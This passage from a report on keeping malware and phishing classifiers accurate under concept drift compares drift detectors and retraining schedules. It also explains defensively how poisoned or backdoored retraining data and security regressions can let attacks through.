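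They sorted each changing family by date and divided it into batches of 50, with 30 samples for training and 20 for testing. Their new detector, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of one batch and calculates

r = (samples outside the boundary) / (samples inside it)

It then applies the same boundary to the next batch and reports drift if r has changed by more than a chosen limit. For example, if 5 of 50 samples were outside the boundary at first and 20 of the next 50 are, r rises from 0.11 to 0.67. With a limit of 0.30, the system would retrain.

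The researchers compared this with a detector that groups similar samples into clusters and with a statistical test of whether two batches have the same distribution. They tried four types of classifier. The results for a small neural network, averaged over the 20 pairs, were:

| When the network was retrained | Accuracy | Reduction in models trained, compared with every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | – |
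| When the one-class detector reported drift | 94.9% | Over 65% |
| When the clustering detector reported drift | 94.8% | Over 58% |
| When the statistical test reported drift | 93.8% | Over 69% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |

With the one-class detector, the team would get about 87% of the gain from constant retraining while training roughly a third as many models.

These figures are weak evidence of recall on new attacks, because every sample was malicious. They are also optimistic, because the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data and chose the detectors' settings using the resulting accuracy. They describe the tuning as giving an upper bound on performance. The drift detectors need no labels in principle, but each one monitored a single malware family, so somebody must already have sorted the samples by family. Each retraining then used 30 labelled samples from the batch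 under test, which would be impossible for a mail service that learns about its misses days later.

Half of each test was the same 20 samples from the comparison family, which also makes the loss without retraining look smaller. If the classifier got all of those 20 right, an accuracy of 82.5% means it recognised only 65% of the changing family.

Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, plan a more relevant comparison on malicious and harmless Windows files, but have published no results yet. Their system separates flags on single files, which mean that an investigator should not trust that verdict, from alarms about a whole week, which mean that the team should reassess the model. Separating them would help an investigator, because one strange email is not a good reason to retrain.

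After a drift alarm, a team should check the feeds and the extractor before any retraining. The Android study suggests that teams could fully automate retraining after an alarm, but that would be dangerous in the mail service. A drift detector might well have reported the dead feed as drift, and an automatic system would then have retrained on the damaged features.

### How retraining can let attacks in

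An attacker may also want the system to retrain. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how attackers can plant data that imitates drift, which causes unnecessary retraining, or data that contradicts a real change, which keeps the classifier from adapting to it.

This risk remains even when the labels are correct. Yang, Lie and Papernot studied a defender who retrains on the samples that a drift detector scores as most unusual. If an attacker alters harmless programs so that they look unusual, the detector may select them, and an expert will correctly label them harmless. As with TrojAI's PDF classifiers, the retrained classifier can learn to label malware as harmless when it contains the same alteration.

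The experiments assumed that the attacker supplied all the samples added in retraining, which exaggerates the danger for a team that gets samples from many sources. Planting more samples did not always help the attacker. When the team also retrained the drift detector, the detector could learn to place programs with the alteration further from ordinary harmless ones. Malware with the same alteration then looked more unusual, and an analyst was more likely to examine it.

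Automatic labelling doesn't solve the problem. *ADAPT*, whose method learns partly from the classifier's own labels, acknowledges that targeted poisoning remains an open challenge. The advice from ASD's ACSC to remove anomalous items before training is hard to follow here, because a new kind of attack is also anomalous and may be exactly what the classifier should be trained on. Checking where the samples came from is more useful. A team could limit how many it accepts from any one source, and investigate if hundreds of unusual but harmless programs arrive from new accounts in the same week. The agencies also advise checking the training database's signature before every training run and stopping if the check fails.

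Retraining can cause misses even without poisoning. *MADAR* (2025) describes how a classifier updated only on new samples can stop detecting older malware, which attackers can then reuse. The Android study could not detect this problem because it tested each retrained model only on current and later samples. Including older attacks in every training set reduces the risk.

An update can also introduce new misses even when overall recall rises. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "security regression" for malware that a classifier caught before an update and misses afterwards. Suppose the old classifier catches 950 of 1,000 phishing emails in the fixed test set, and the new one catches 960. Recall has risen from 95% to 96%, but the new classifier may catch 30 emails that the old one missed and miss 20 that the old one caught. The team should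 look at those 20 before releasing the update. If they all imitate the same bank, that bank's customers would be less safe after the update.
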